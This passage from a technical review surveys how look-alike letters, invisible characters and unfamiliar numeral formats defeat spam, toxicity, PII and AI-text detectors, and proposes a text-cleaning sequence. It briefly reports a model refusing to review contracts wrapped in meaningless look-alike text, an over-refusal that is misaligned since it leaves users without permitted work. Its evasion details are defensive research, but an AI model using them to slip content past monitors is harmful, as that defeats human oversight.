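| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 77% |

The averages do not show some complete failures. Llama always identified the numerals of Myanmar and of Adlam, a West African script, but never converted them correctly. Several models misidentified Osmanya, a script for Somali, as the script of the Osage people of North America.

A monitor's work is closer to converting numbers than to calculating with them. To apply the bank's rule to १२,५००, a model has to recognize the amount and compare it with 10,000. The large drop in arithmetic performance therefore probably overstates how difficult the monitor's task is. The models also had to answer in the same script as the question, so some errors may have come from writing the result rather than reading the numbers. They also had to answer without showing any working.

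The wording of the prompt made a considerable difference. Naming the script did not help, but translating the operation ("plus" or "divided by") into a language that uses the script did. A list that matched each unfamiliar digit with its Western equivalent helped most. Operators who use a language model as a monitor could include such a list in the prompt, though converting the digits beforehand is simpler and more reliable.

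Reddy and colleagues also analysed which factors predicted a correct answer. Accuracy was lower when the tokenizer used more tokens per digit. It was also lower for every other script in the analysis than for Western digits, with the smallest effect for Persian numerals and the largest for Chinese ones. The Chinese sums used the full notation, with characters for hundreds and ten thousands, so they tested more than the ability to read unfamiliar digits. The analysis left out Gemini and five of the scripts because their scores were too low for reliable estimates.

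The other five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B, BLOOMZ 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, which have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of them could rarely even name the script. Llama averaged 62% on that task, Gemma 38%, Olmo 11% and the other two 2% or less. These results matter because operators often choose small models for monitoring to save money. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores of the large ones in particular may not apply to their successors.

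In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the Western digits and changed only the separators. They compared six formats and counted how often each appears in samples from four large collections of training text. The last column below gives their statistical estimates as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

| Format | Share of formatted numbers in the text samples | Odds of a right answer, relative to the first format |
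|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |

For example, a model that gets 90% of a set of sums right in the first format has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.10 gives about 0.9 to 1 in the second format, or a little under 50% right.

The format with an apostrophe was the rarest but not the hardest, so frequency alone does not explain the differences. Reddy and colleagues point out that numbers with points between groups often appear in training text as IP addresses, the numerical addresses of computers on the internet. The models may therefore have seen the pattern many times without learning to read it as an amount.

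Most of the models handled all six formats fairly well when they could answer in any format. Accuracy fell when they had to answer in the format of the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt then raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, while describing the separators had almost no effect. Much of the difficulty was therefore in producing the format, which a monitor does not need to do.

*ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) tested a simpler skill, reading numbers in Arabic text, on many more models. It gave 71 models up to 210 questions each, in six equal groups: numbers in Arabic digits, numbers in Western digits, addresses, dates, quantities and prices. The models answered under four kinds of prompt.

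| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 28.8% |
| Question and an instruction to think step by step | 29.7% |
| Three examples | 74.5% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 80.1% |

Individual scores ranged from 0% to 99%, and some models' scores varied widely between prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% with three plain examples but only 30% when the examples included reasoning. The model's ability to read Arabic numbers is unlikely to have changed that much between the two prompts. A program extracted the answers and, if it found no recognizable marker, often took the last number in the response. Some low scores may therefore reflect how a model phrased its answer.

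Alhumud and colleagues conclude that reading numbers and following a required format are separate abilities. A monitor needs both if another program has to read its verdict. But the benchmark contains no harmful messages, so it can't measure how many a monitor would miss.

### Identity numbers by country

Monitors that look for private data have to determine what a number denotes. Email and IP addresses have the same form everywhere, but passport, tax, health and bank account numbers differ between countries. Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, list about 336 types of personally identifiable information (PII) across 13 locales. India, for example, has Aadhaar numbers for identity and PAN numbers for tax, while Poland has a different set.

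The project measured the work of human annotators who marked private data in texts, not the performance of a detector. In the pilot phase, the annotators had trouble distinguishing similar types and interpreting culture-specific identifiers. Distinguishing types with a pattern is even harder, because numbers of several types may have the same length.

Many identity numbers include a check digit, which a program can compute from the other digits. Payment cards and Swedish personal numbers use the Luhn algorithm. The program starts from the right and doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 if the result is above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10.

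| Digit | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 2 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| After subtracting 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The sum is 20, so 27482 passes. Changing any one digit would make it fail. The monitor has to convert unfamiliar digits and remove separators before this calculation, or it will reject a valid number.

A check digit removes many false alarms, but not all. One in ten random numbers passes the Luhn test, so among 10,000 random order numbers of the right length, about 1,000 would still look like card numbers. Check-digit calculations vary by country, and a test for the wrong country will reject most valid numbers.

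Some identity numbers also contain a date in an unusual form. A Polish PESEL number starts with the person's birth date, but for anyone born from 2000 to 2099, the month is 20 higher. Someone born on 3 April 2008 has a number that starts with 082403. A pattern that accepts only months from 01 to 12 would miss the PESEL numbers of all children.

The format can also be misleading. Brazil's personal tax number, the CPF, has eleven digits in the form 123.456.789-00. A payment rule that accepts points between groups of digits would treat the first nine as an amount over 123 million. A short number such as 24 could be someone's age, the start of an address or neither. It has no check digit, so only the surrounding words can indicate which.

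### RECAP: patterns combined with a language model

RECAP, a system from the data company Centific, combines patterns for each locale with a language model that uses context. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested it on private data in 13 locales. This study measures detectors directly, unlike the numeracy studies.

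RECAP works in three phases. First, regular expressions find numbers with a regular structure, while GPT-4o looks for names, addresses, usernames and passwords. Second, if several patterns match the same number, GPT-4o uses the context to choose a label. Third, the system removes overlapping results, such as an age of 24 inside the address "24 Lincoln Avenue". It also uses GPT-4o to confirm ages and card security codes, giving it the sentences immediately before and after the number.

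Rajgarhia and colleagues compared RECAP with GPT-4o alone and with existing models that recognise names of people, places and organisations. They measured recall (the detection rate) and precision, the share of a system's findings that were correct.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Name-recognition models | 0.362 | 0.395 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.437 | 0.795 |
| RECAP | 0.605 | 0.729 |

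RECAP found the most, but it still missed about 40% of the private items. Its precision was lower than that of GPT-4o alone, meaning a larger share of its findings were false alarms. Across locales, recall ranged from 0.453 for Vietnamese to 0.786 for Belgian Dutch.

RECAP is not directly comparable with the name-recognition models, because it covers more than 300 types of private data and they cover only a few general categories. In Vietnamese, for example, RECAP had 2,250 items to find and the name-recognition model had 242. The comparison with GPT-4o on its own is fairer, because both systems looked for the same types.

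The scoring required a system to mark exactly the right characters, so finding all but one digit of a phone number counted as a miss. But the label didn't have to be correct, so a tax number marked as a passport number could still count as a success. Ignoring the label makes sense for a program that blacks out private data, but less sense for one that has to treat types of data differently.

Experts created the test data by writing roughly 1,500 texts on subjects such as finance, travel and healthcare, then inserting invented private data. If the invented numbers followed the same official formats as RECAP's patterns, they were easier to detect than numbers in real messages, where people leave out hyphens, add spaces and mistype digits. The results are broken down by locale, not number format, so it is unclear how many misses came from unfamiliar digits or separators.

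## How learned monitors react to altered characters

A learned monitor scores a message rather than matching it against a list, so an altered letter does not automatically defeat it. The alteration sometimes barely changes the score and sometimes drops it from near certainty to almost zero. Several studies have measured this effect by altering characters in messages without changing the wording.

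### How an altered word loses its weight

Suppose a simple spam classifier has a weight for every word in its vocabulary. Training has given "free" a weight of 2, "prize" 2.5 and "claim" 1. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 3 because most messages are harmless, and converts the total t to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The message "claim free prize" has a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92.

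If someone replaces the p in "prize" with a Cyrillic р, the altered word is not in the vocabulary and has no weight, so the total falls to 0 and the score to 0.50. Replacing a letter in "free" with a look-alike as well lowers the total to −2 and the score to 0.12. These changes remove evidence of spam without adding any evidence that the message is harmless, and what remains looks much like ordinary text.

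Neural classifiers combine evidence in more complicated ways, but they can lose it for the same reason. How much they lose depends partly on the units they split text into.

### Words, characters, subwords and bytes

A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary of whole words. It either skips any word outside that vocabulary or replaces it with a placeholder used for all unknown words. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) gives the example "I hate this album". If "hate" contains invisible characters, the model receives "I this album" or "I [unknown] this album", neither of which shows that the writer disliked the album.

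A character-level model has a much smaller vocabulary of letters and signs. If it skips characters outside this vocabulary, invisible characters inserted into "hate" disappear, which restores the word. Skipping doesn't repair a look-alike substitution, because removing the Cyrillic а leaves "hte".

Subword models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in their vocabulary. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and the basis for many classifiers. Such models cope fairly well with typing errors, because a misspelled English word still consists of Latin letters in common combinations. But a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters produces pieces that were rare in the training text. BERT's tokenizer also replaces a whole word with a placeholder if any of its characters is missing from the vocabulary.

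Byte-level models need no placeholder, since the 256 byte values can represent any text. They split the altered word into a longer series of rare tokens. Wood, writing as paultendo in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, gives the example of "assumes", which is normally a single token but breaks into several if its first letter is Cyrillic. He cites a measurement by Creo and Pudasaini in which replacing 10% of a text's characters changed 70% of its tokens. The proportion of changed tokens is higher because one token usually covers several characters. All the information in the word still reaches the model, but the model can use it only if it has learned in training what such sequences mean.

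Pajola and Conti compared word-level and character-level models. They trained six classifiers to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using a collection of 1.6 million. They then inserted invisible characters into the negative words of about 75,000 negative tweets. The table shows how many of these tweets each model wrongly classified as positive.

| Model | Unknown items | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | Several per negative word |
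|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, words | Skipped | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Linear, characters | Skipped | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Neural, words | Skipped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Neural, words | Placeholder | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Neural, characters | Skipped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Neural, characters | Placeholder | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |

In the neural word-level models, adding one invisible character to a word did as much damage as adding several, because one was enough to make the word unknown. The neural character-level model that skipped unknown characters was the only one that did not perform worse. Its error rate fell slightly, so preparing the altered tweets probably changed something else too, such as the spacing.

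Pajola and Conti conclude that models with a placeholder are generally more vulnerable. Their figures support this for character-based models but not for word-based models, which performed almost identically with and without a placeholder.

### From visible typos to *Bad Characters*

The earliest tests used changes that any reader could see. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes a test in which researchers put dots or spaces inside toxic words or swapped two letters, and a toxicity-scoring service gave the comments lower scores. Technology Networks' *Hate Speech Detecting-AIs Tricked by Typos* reports that a group at Aalto University in Finland tested seven hate-speech detectors and that altered spelling caused all seven to fail.

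Pajola and Conti tested invisible changes on 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 1,094 hateful tweets, each with at least one negative word. Two toxicity detectors and four sentiment analysers were the closest to text monitors. The other services included translators and tools that infer a writer's mood or personality. The table gives the median score for each set of tweets, where 1 means highly toxic or negative.

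| Service | Original | One invisible character per negative word | Several per negative word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator (offensiveness) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend (sentiment) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language (sentiment) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding (sentiment) | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
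| Microsoft Text Analytics (sentiment) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Eleven of the 12 services, all except Amazon's sentiment analyser, gave different results for the altered tweets, and eight were strongly affected. The toxicity detectors held up fairly well. Pajola and Conti suggest that these detectors work with characters because people misspell so many words on social media, but they could not look inside the services to check. A median can also hide large drops for individual tweets.

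Later in 2021, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found more serious failures in a broader study, *Bad Characters*. They tested five open and three commercial models on translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, finding names, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Besides invisible characters, they used look-alikes, direction controls and control characters that delete their neighbours. They made zero to five changes to each text.

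A single change to the characters in a text could reduce a model's performance considerably, and three made most of the models useless. In one example, a toxicity classifier's score for an insulting sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, a model's confidence that two sentences contradicted each other fell from 99.8% to 0.3%. Google's translator turned "paypal" with a Cyrillic а into the Russian word for "dad".

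Google Perspective was among the systems that Boucher and colleagues found vulnerable, although it had resisted fairly well in Pajola and Conti's zero-width study. The difference is probably due to the method. Pajola and Conti applied one fixed rule to every tweet without querying the service, whereas Boucher and colleagues used a program that queried the model repeatedly and kept the most damaging changes. This took about seven minutes per sentence for the translation model. Their results therefore show what a patient adversary could achieve, and a monitor would normally lose much less accuracy on text altered at random or by accident.

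Byte-level tokenizers have become common since 2021, so many models no longer reduce an unfamiliar word to a placeholder. Large language models can also infer an altered word from the rest of the sentence far better than the classifiers of that time could. The services may have improved too, because both teams reported their findings to the companies. But tokenizers still do little to repair altered text. According to Wood, those of OpenAI's recent models and Meta's Llama apply no normalization. Many operators also still use small classifiers, which remain fragile in recent tests.

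### Spam in text messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested spam filters that people use on their phones, along with public models and seven classifiers of their own. They trained the seven classifiers on most of a collection of about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024 and set aside 300 spam messages to alter. They also sent altered messages between real phones to check whether the changes survived delivery. Look-alikes and invisible characters survived, but direction controls did not.

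The table shows the share of spam that some of these filters detected. For the "extra letters" column, the researchers added at most one visible letter to each common spam word.

| Filter | Unaltered | Extra letters | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word counts) | 76.8% | 16.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| CNN | 85.5% | 40.3% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
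| LSTM | 93.9% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Public model based on RoBERTa | 99.7% | 86.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Mezo (phone app) | 89.6% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (phone app) | 78.5% | 66.7% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (phone app) | 79.3% | 68.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

The SVM most resembles the simple classifier with word weights. Its detection rate was the same for invisible characters as for look-alikes, which makes sense because both leave it with unknown words. The detection rate of the LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, fell much less, possibly because unknown words were more common in spam than in ordinary messages during training, so the placeholder for them became evidence of spam.

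BERT missed few messages with extra letters or invisible characters but more than half of those with look-alikes. Its standard tokenizer removes zero-width characters, which probably explains much of the difference. RoBERTa, a later model, has a byte-level tokenizer that keeps them. BERT's tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, though, because two public models based on BERT lost about 20 percentage points when messages contained invisible characters.

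Salman and colleagues then retrained BERT on altered spam, partly to test whether training on one kind of change helps a model detect another. Training on every kind raised its detection rate for look-alikes from 41.3% to 99.5%, while training on only extra letters and invisible characters raised it to 79.7%. The second model detected other visible misspellings almost as well as the first, though it hadn't trained on them. Its training on misspelled words in Latin letters carried over only partly to words with foreign letters.

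The paper is inconsistent about whether the messages for the full retraining came from the test set or the training set. If they came from the test set, the 99.5% may be too high. Many of the percentages also fit a set of 392 messages better than the stated 300. Neither problem could explain losses as large as those in the table.

### AI-written text

Unlike spam filters, detectors of AI-written text judge how a text is written rather than what it is about. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a RoBERTa-based detector on English text, replacing a growing share of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes.

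| Share of characters replaced | Average number of replacements per text | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

Creanga and Dinu attribute the drop to tokens that become rare or unknown and so fall outside the statistics the detector learned. RoBERTa's tokens can become rare but not unknown, because its byte-level tokenizer can represent every character. Creanga and Dinu do not explain why the drop levels off at 20%.

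The same detector still caught 95% of texts after another language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human. Changing the code points was therefore a more effective way to evade it than changing almost all the wording. When the researchers converted the look-alikes back to Latin letters before tokenization, only 2% of the texts escaped, which confirms that the characters caused the misses.

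The detector was unreliable even on unaltered text. At its default threshold, it flagged 76.3% of the human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. A much stricter threshold removed these false alarms but reduced the detection rate to 1.2%. Creanga and Dinu could not find a threshold that worked well, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect AUROC they report for scientific abstracts, since a perfect AUROC would mean that such a threshold exists. The fall from 100% to 59% therefore shows how sensitive this detector is to altered characters, but it is weak evidence of how well other detectors would do.

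Another experiment used a program that extracts the verbs from a text to represent the events it describes. With 30% of the characters replaced, the program still ran on about 95% of the texts, but most of the verbs it returned were different. It gave no error message, so an operator would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Company names in financial headlines

Some automated trading systems use language models to read the news. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built such a system to measure what altered headlines could cost. For each headline, a model identifies the company and then judges whether the news is good or bad. The system combines this judgement with a price forecast and decides whether to buy, hold or sell.

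The researchers put look-alike characters in the company names in headlines. FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, failed on 99% of the altered headlines. It could not match the name to a stock, so the system ignored the news even when the rest of the headline was clear. In a second test, they added a sentence that a web browser hides but a program can read, and FinBERT misjudged 67% of the headlines. The characters in that sentence were normal, and the failure occurred because the reader and the program received different text.

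Rizvani and colleagues simulated 14 months of trading with altered news on a single day. In the worst case, the altered news reduced annual returns by 17.7 percentage points, but the average loss was about 3% of the cumulative return. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed the loss.

A text monitor can have the same weakness if it has to recognise the name of a particular person or company, such as someone under threat or a business that fraudsters often impersonate. Context may show that a word is a company's name without showing which company, so even a model that interprets the rest of the message correctly can fail to identify who is named.

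### Do strong language models read through the changes?

Wood, who also publishes as paultendo, claims that the strongest language models are not fooled by look-alike characters. In *The new DDoS* (2026), he describes more than 130 requests to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote three documents for these tests: a software licence, a consulting contract and instructions for a patient leaving hospital after a heart attack. Nearly all the results are for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have replaced.

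Both models found all 23 of the points he was looking for in the licence, with or without look-alike characters. In the consulting contract, he altered words such as "not" and "without", whose loss could reverse the meaning of a clause, and both models interpreted all of these words correctly. They also correctly interpreted all 28 uses of "not" in the medical instructions, even in a version with 54% of the lowercase letters replaced.

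Replacing 57% of the contract's lowercase letters increased its length from 881 to 4,567 tokens for GPT-5.2 and from 975 to 5,209 for Sonnet. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an operator who uses a large model as a monitor could pay about five times as much to process the same document.

Wood's tests were small, and he ran each version three to five times at a setting meant to make the answers repeatable, so the repetitions add little independent evidence. The scores also varied more than he implies in his summary. Sonnet identified an average of 26.2 of the 30 risky terms in the unaltered licence, 22.0 after three substitutions and 28.0 after twelve. These differences look more like ordinary variation between answers than a consistent loss, but they don't rule out an effect from the look-alikes.

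Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, found only 10 of the 23 points even in the clean licence. Sonnet refused to answer whenever Wood surrounded a contract with meaningless look-alike text, even if the contract itself was unaltered. An operator who uses such a model as a monitor has to decide how to handle a message when the model returns no verdict.

### When the model restores the wrong text

Wood's altered words were nearly always the words a reader would expect. He argues that the gap in "shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid" has only one sensible reading. Without the visible gap, the contract could just as well say "shall be limited", but the gap shows that a word is missing, and "not" is then easy to guess. His tests therefore cannot show what happens when the altered word is unexpected.

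*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to discourage students from pasting their homework into a chatbot. The researchers started with 164 exam questions from a university mathematics course and kept the 69 that consisted only of text. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini but did not name the versions.

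At first, look-alikes had little effect. The models could answer well-known questions even when nearly every character had been replaced and people found the text hard to read. They also filled in missing words. One textbook exercise asks about the product of "a nonzero rational number and an irrational number". When the researchers left out the word "rational", the models answered as if it were still there.

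The researchers then changed a detail in each question and wrote the new detail with a look-alike character. One classic puzzle starts with an 8-gallon jug of water. In the altered version, a person sees a 6-gallon jug, but the model does not recognise the 6 as a digit. Gemini solved the puzzle for an 8-gallon jug. In another question, ChatGPT treated "7x" as "x", which is how the exercise usually appears.

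In some cases, altering fewer characters caused more confusion. When one question contained the same look-alike of the digit 7 four times, ChatGPT read it as the Greek letter π and solved the problem with that symbol throughout. When only one 7 was altered, ChatGPT reported that some symbols had not displayed properly, substituted the usual textbook series and solved that.

Alexander and colleagues eventually got a wrong answer to every question, after an average of about 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini. But they kept trying until they succeeded, so the result does not show how often a model would fail on a question altered only once. In at least one case they altered no characters, so the new wording alone misled the model. A fair comparison would also have tested every reworded question in ordinary characters.

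The two sets of results are compatible. In both, the models probably used context to replace characters they did not recognise. This produced the right text in Wood's documents, where the writer had used the expected word, and the wrong text in the exam questions, where the writer had not.

### Why a monitor misses what a larger model understands

A large language model has processed enormous amounts of text, including misspellings, decorative lettering and many scripts. It can often connect a strange series of tokens with a familiar word and use the rest of the document to check the match. A small classifier usually learns from a much narrower set of examples, most of them in ordinary characters, so it has had less opportunity to learn that "frее" with two Cyrillic letters means the same as "free".

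How a monitor reacts depends on its task as well as its size. Wood argues that filters match particular tokens, while language models reconstruct meaning. This describes word lists and AI-text detectors well. An AI-text detector uses the tokens themselves as evidence, so understanding the sentence would not restore what the look-alike characters have changed. The distinction is less clear for a spam filter, which could in principle learn to reconstruct altered words too. The retrained BERT shows that even a fairly small classifier can improve greatly when trained on suitable examples.

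Wood also uses the distinction to explain the trading study, where a model had to match a name to a stock. But Rizvani and colleagues report that their manipulations also worked on systems using other models, including OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. Part of that success may come from the hidden sentences, which a strong model can easily read. The result is still a reason to doubt that general-purpose models are safe in every task.

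The difference in ability is most serious when a small monitor screens messages for a large model, because the monitor can pass a message it failed to recognise and the model can then understand and act on it. Research on chatbot guardrails has found that this happens in practice.

Using a large model as the monitor reduces the problem, but the model may correct the text without mentioning the alterations. In Wood's tests, GPT-5.2 never reported the look-alikes while reviewing the consulting contract, while Sonnet reported them in four of five runs. When he asked directly about signs of manipulation, both models found the substitutions every time. An operator who wants to know about altered characters should therefore ask about them or check the code points with a separate program. Even after a correct review, the original document still contains the look-alikes, so a lawyer who later searches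 it for "not" could miss an important clause.

A language model can use context to restore an altered letter in "free prize" because few other words would fit. Context helps least with details that the surrounding words do not predict, such as the digits in an account number. Any of the ten digits would make sense there, so the model has to recognise the altered character or guess.

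## Cleaning text before a monitor reads it

Before the monitor scores a message, an operator can undo many alterations by normalizing the text, removing invisible characters and replacing look-alikes. The order of these steps affects the result. The operator also has to decide who receives the cleaned text.

### A cleaning sequence

For a learned monitor, a workable sequence has six steps:

1. Decode the message by converting its bytes to code points and expanding escapes such as &#65;.
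2. Store the message as it arrived, and make all further changes to a copy.
3. Normalize the copy with NFKC.
4. Remove invisible characters, except where the writing system needs them, and normalize again.
5. Find words that mix scripts and replace their look-alikes with letters of the expected script.
6. Classify the copy, and run any rules for numbers on the original too.

Suppose someone sends the word Paris and a year, with an escape for the P, a Cyrillic а, a soft hyphen and full-width digits.

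| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Message as it arrived | &#80;а[soft hyphen]ris ２０２６ |
| Decode | Pа[soft hyphen]ris ２０２６ |
| Normalize | Pа[soft hyphen]ris 2026 |
| Remove invisible characters | Pаris 2026, still with a Cyrillic а |
| Replace look-alikes | Paris 2026 |

Decoding comes first because an escape consists of ASCII characters, which the later steps do not change. Normalization comes before the look-alike step because some look-alikes are stylistic variants of foreign letters. For example, NFKC turns 𝚨, a mathematical bold alpha, into the ordinary Greek Α, which even a short table of look-alikes contains. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) used the reverse order, which would leave 𝚨 as a Greek letter because the paper's table does not list it. For long s, the operator still needs a skeleton computed from the original text.

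Invisible characters have to be removed before the look-alike step (step 5) because many programs treat a zero width space as the end of a word. A Cyrillic letter between two such spaces would count as a separate word in a single script, so step 5 would skip it.

Step 5 covers only mixed words, so that Russian and Greek sentences stay intact. It therefore also leaves an all-Cyrillic ѕсоре unchanged.

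### Private copy or shared text

The operator can give the cleaned copy only to the monitor, or replace the message with it for every later reader and program. Cleaning errors affect only the monitor's verdict unless the operator replaces the message, in which case they also change the text that readers receive.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) cleans English text for a detector of AI-written text. Among other steps, it removes all combining marks and all invisible format characters. The detector loses little when "café" becomes "cafe". But the same cleaning would turn the Hindi word कुल ("total") into कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow"), because the sign for the vowel u is a combining mark. It would also split many emoji into their parts.

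If the monitor cleans only a private copy, the alterations remain in every message it passes on. The next program may then interpret the message differently from the monitor, and a chatbot may receive text that no person can see. Cleaning the message itself removes this mismatch, provided the monitor checks exactly the text it passes on.

A few changes are safe enough to make for everyone, such as converting to NFC, replacing noncharacters with � and removing tag characters that do not form a flag. A chatbot's operator might go further and clean the model's input while showing users their own text unchanged. But if a programmer asks the chatbot why two variable names that look the same are different, cleaning would remove the Cyrillic letter that explains it.

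### Altering harmless text too

In most tests of robustness, researchers alter only the texts that the monitor should flag. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, and Creanga and Dinu altered only machine-written text. These tests don't measure how a monitor treats harmless messages containing the same characters, which people can unknowingly copy from a web page.

Shill and Nandi altered both classes, a method they call two-sided evaluation. They tested nine detectors of AI-written text. Seven use a language model to calculate how probable a text's words are: Binoculars, Lastde, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, and two older measures, log-likelihood and log-rank. The other two, RADAR and a version of RoBERTa, are trained classifiers.

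The main test used 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, a public benchmark, and eleven altered versions of each. For each detector, Shill and Nandi used half of the unaltered human documents to set a threshold that flagged 1% of them. They confirmed that each detector also flagged about 1% of the other half, then kept the thresholds fixed.

The table shows the results for zero-width characters. The one-sided AUROC compares altered AI text with unaltered human text, as most studies do. The two-sided AUROC compares altered AI text with altered human text.

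| Detector | AI text flagged, unaltered | AI text flagged, altered | Human text flagged, altered | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 6% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
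| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Log-rank | 23% | 79% | 81% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.47 |

With zero-width characters added, the log-likelihood detector flagged nearly every document, including 98.5% of the human ones. Its AUROC on the one-sided measure still rose from 0.752 to an almost perfect 0.996. A character that recurs throughout a text is easy to predict, so the added characters probably made the human documents look as predictable as machine writing.

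RADAR's AUROC also rose, from 0.87 to 0.96, while its detection rate fell from 24% to zero. The altered AI texts scored higher than most unaltered human documents but stayed below the threshold.

Shill and Nandi examined 162 combinations of detector and alteration across two collections, RAID and DetectRL. The one-sided AUROC improved in 39 of them, but the two-sided AUROC did not improve significantly in any. Replacing GPT-Neo with a stronger pair of Falcon models made Fast-DetectGPT more accurate on unaltered text, but it then flagged 99.9% of altered human documents, up from 2%.

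Cleaning reversed the damage from zero-width characters. Shill and Nandi removed these characters, replaced look-alikes and applied NFKC, which made 97% of the documents byte-identical to the originals. All nine detectors returned to their normal detection rates at the same thresholds. Log-likelihood had flagged 98.5% of human documents before cleaning and flagged 1.0% afterward. Cleaning can't make a detector better than it is on ordinary text, so log-likelihood's detection rate went back to 21%.

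The 98.5% figure comes from an extreme case. The alteration inserted so many characters that almost no three-letter sequence survived, whereas text copied from a web page may contain one or two inserted characters. The documents were also all in English and at least 30 words long. Many messages are shorter, and short texts can cause false alarms even when unaltered. When Shill and Nandi cut human-written texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of them.

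### Why 47 pairs did better than the full table

Shill and Nandi used a table of only 47 look-alike pairs, nearly all of them Cyrillic and Greek letters that resemble Latin ones. They compared it with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's table that map to an ASCII character.

| Collection | Table | Altered characters restored | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
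| RAID | Full | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The full table restored more characters than the short one but did not improve detection further. On RAID, detection of AI text with look-alikes recovered to 86–104% of its normal level with the short table and 80–105% with the full one, depending on the detector. The full table also increased false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short table did so for none.

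Replacing more characters helps a learned monitor only if the result is the text the writer meant. Unicode's table, made for comparing skeletons, turns a look-alike of capital I into a small l, so a detector reading the cleaned text receives a misspelled word. The full table also changes characters in ordinary writing, probably including curly quotation marks and dashes, which an AI-text detector may use as evidence.

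The comparison favours the short table in two ways. First, the detection rates come from RAID, and the short table's pairs almost exactly match the letters that RAID's alteration uses. The full table could therefore add only 0.6 percentage points there, whereas the short table did much worse on DetectRL. Second, the version with the full table also seems to have reduced repeated spaces to one, since it repaired texts with extra spaces and the short table alone often did not. When Shill and Nandi added that step to the short table, false alarms increased for one detector, so the fairer comparison is four detectors against one.

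A short table therefore suits an operator who knows which look-alikes to expect. Even on RAID, the table missed one. RAID replaces capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the table contains only the Greek one. As a result, cleaning exactly restored only 31% of the documents with look-alikes, although nearly all their text was right. An operator can find such gaps by listing the foreign letters left in mixed words after cleaning.

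### Cleaning at use and cleaning the training data

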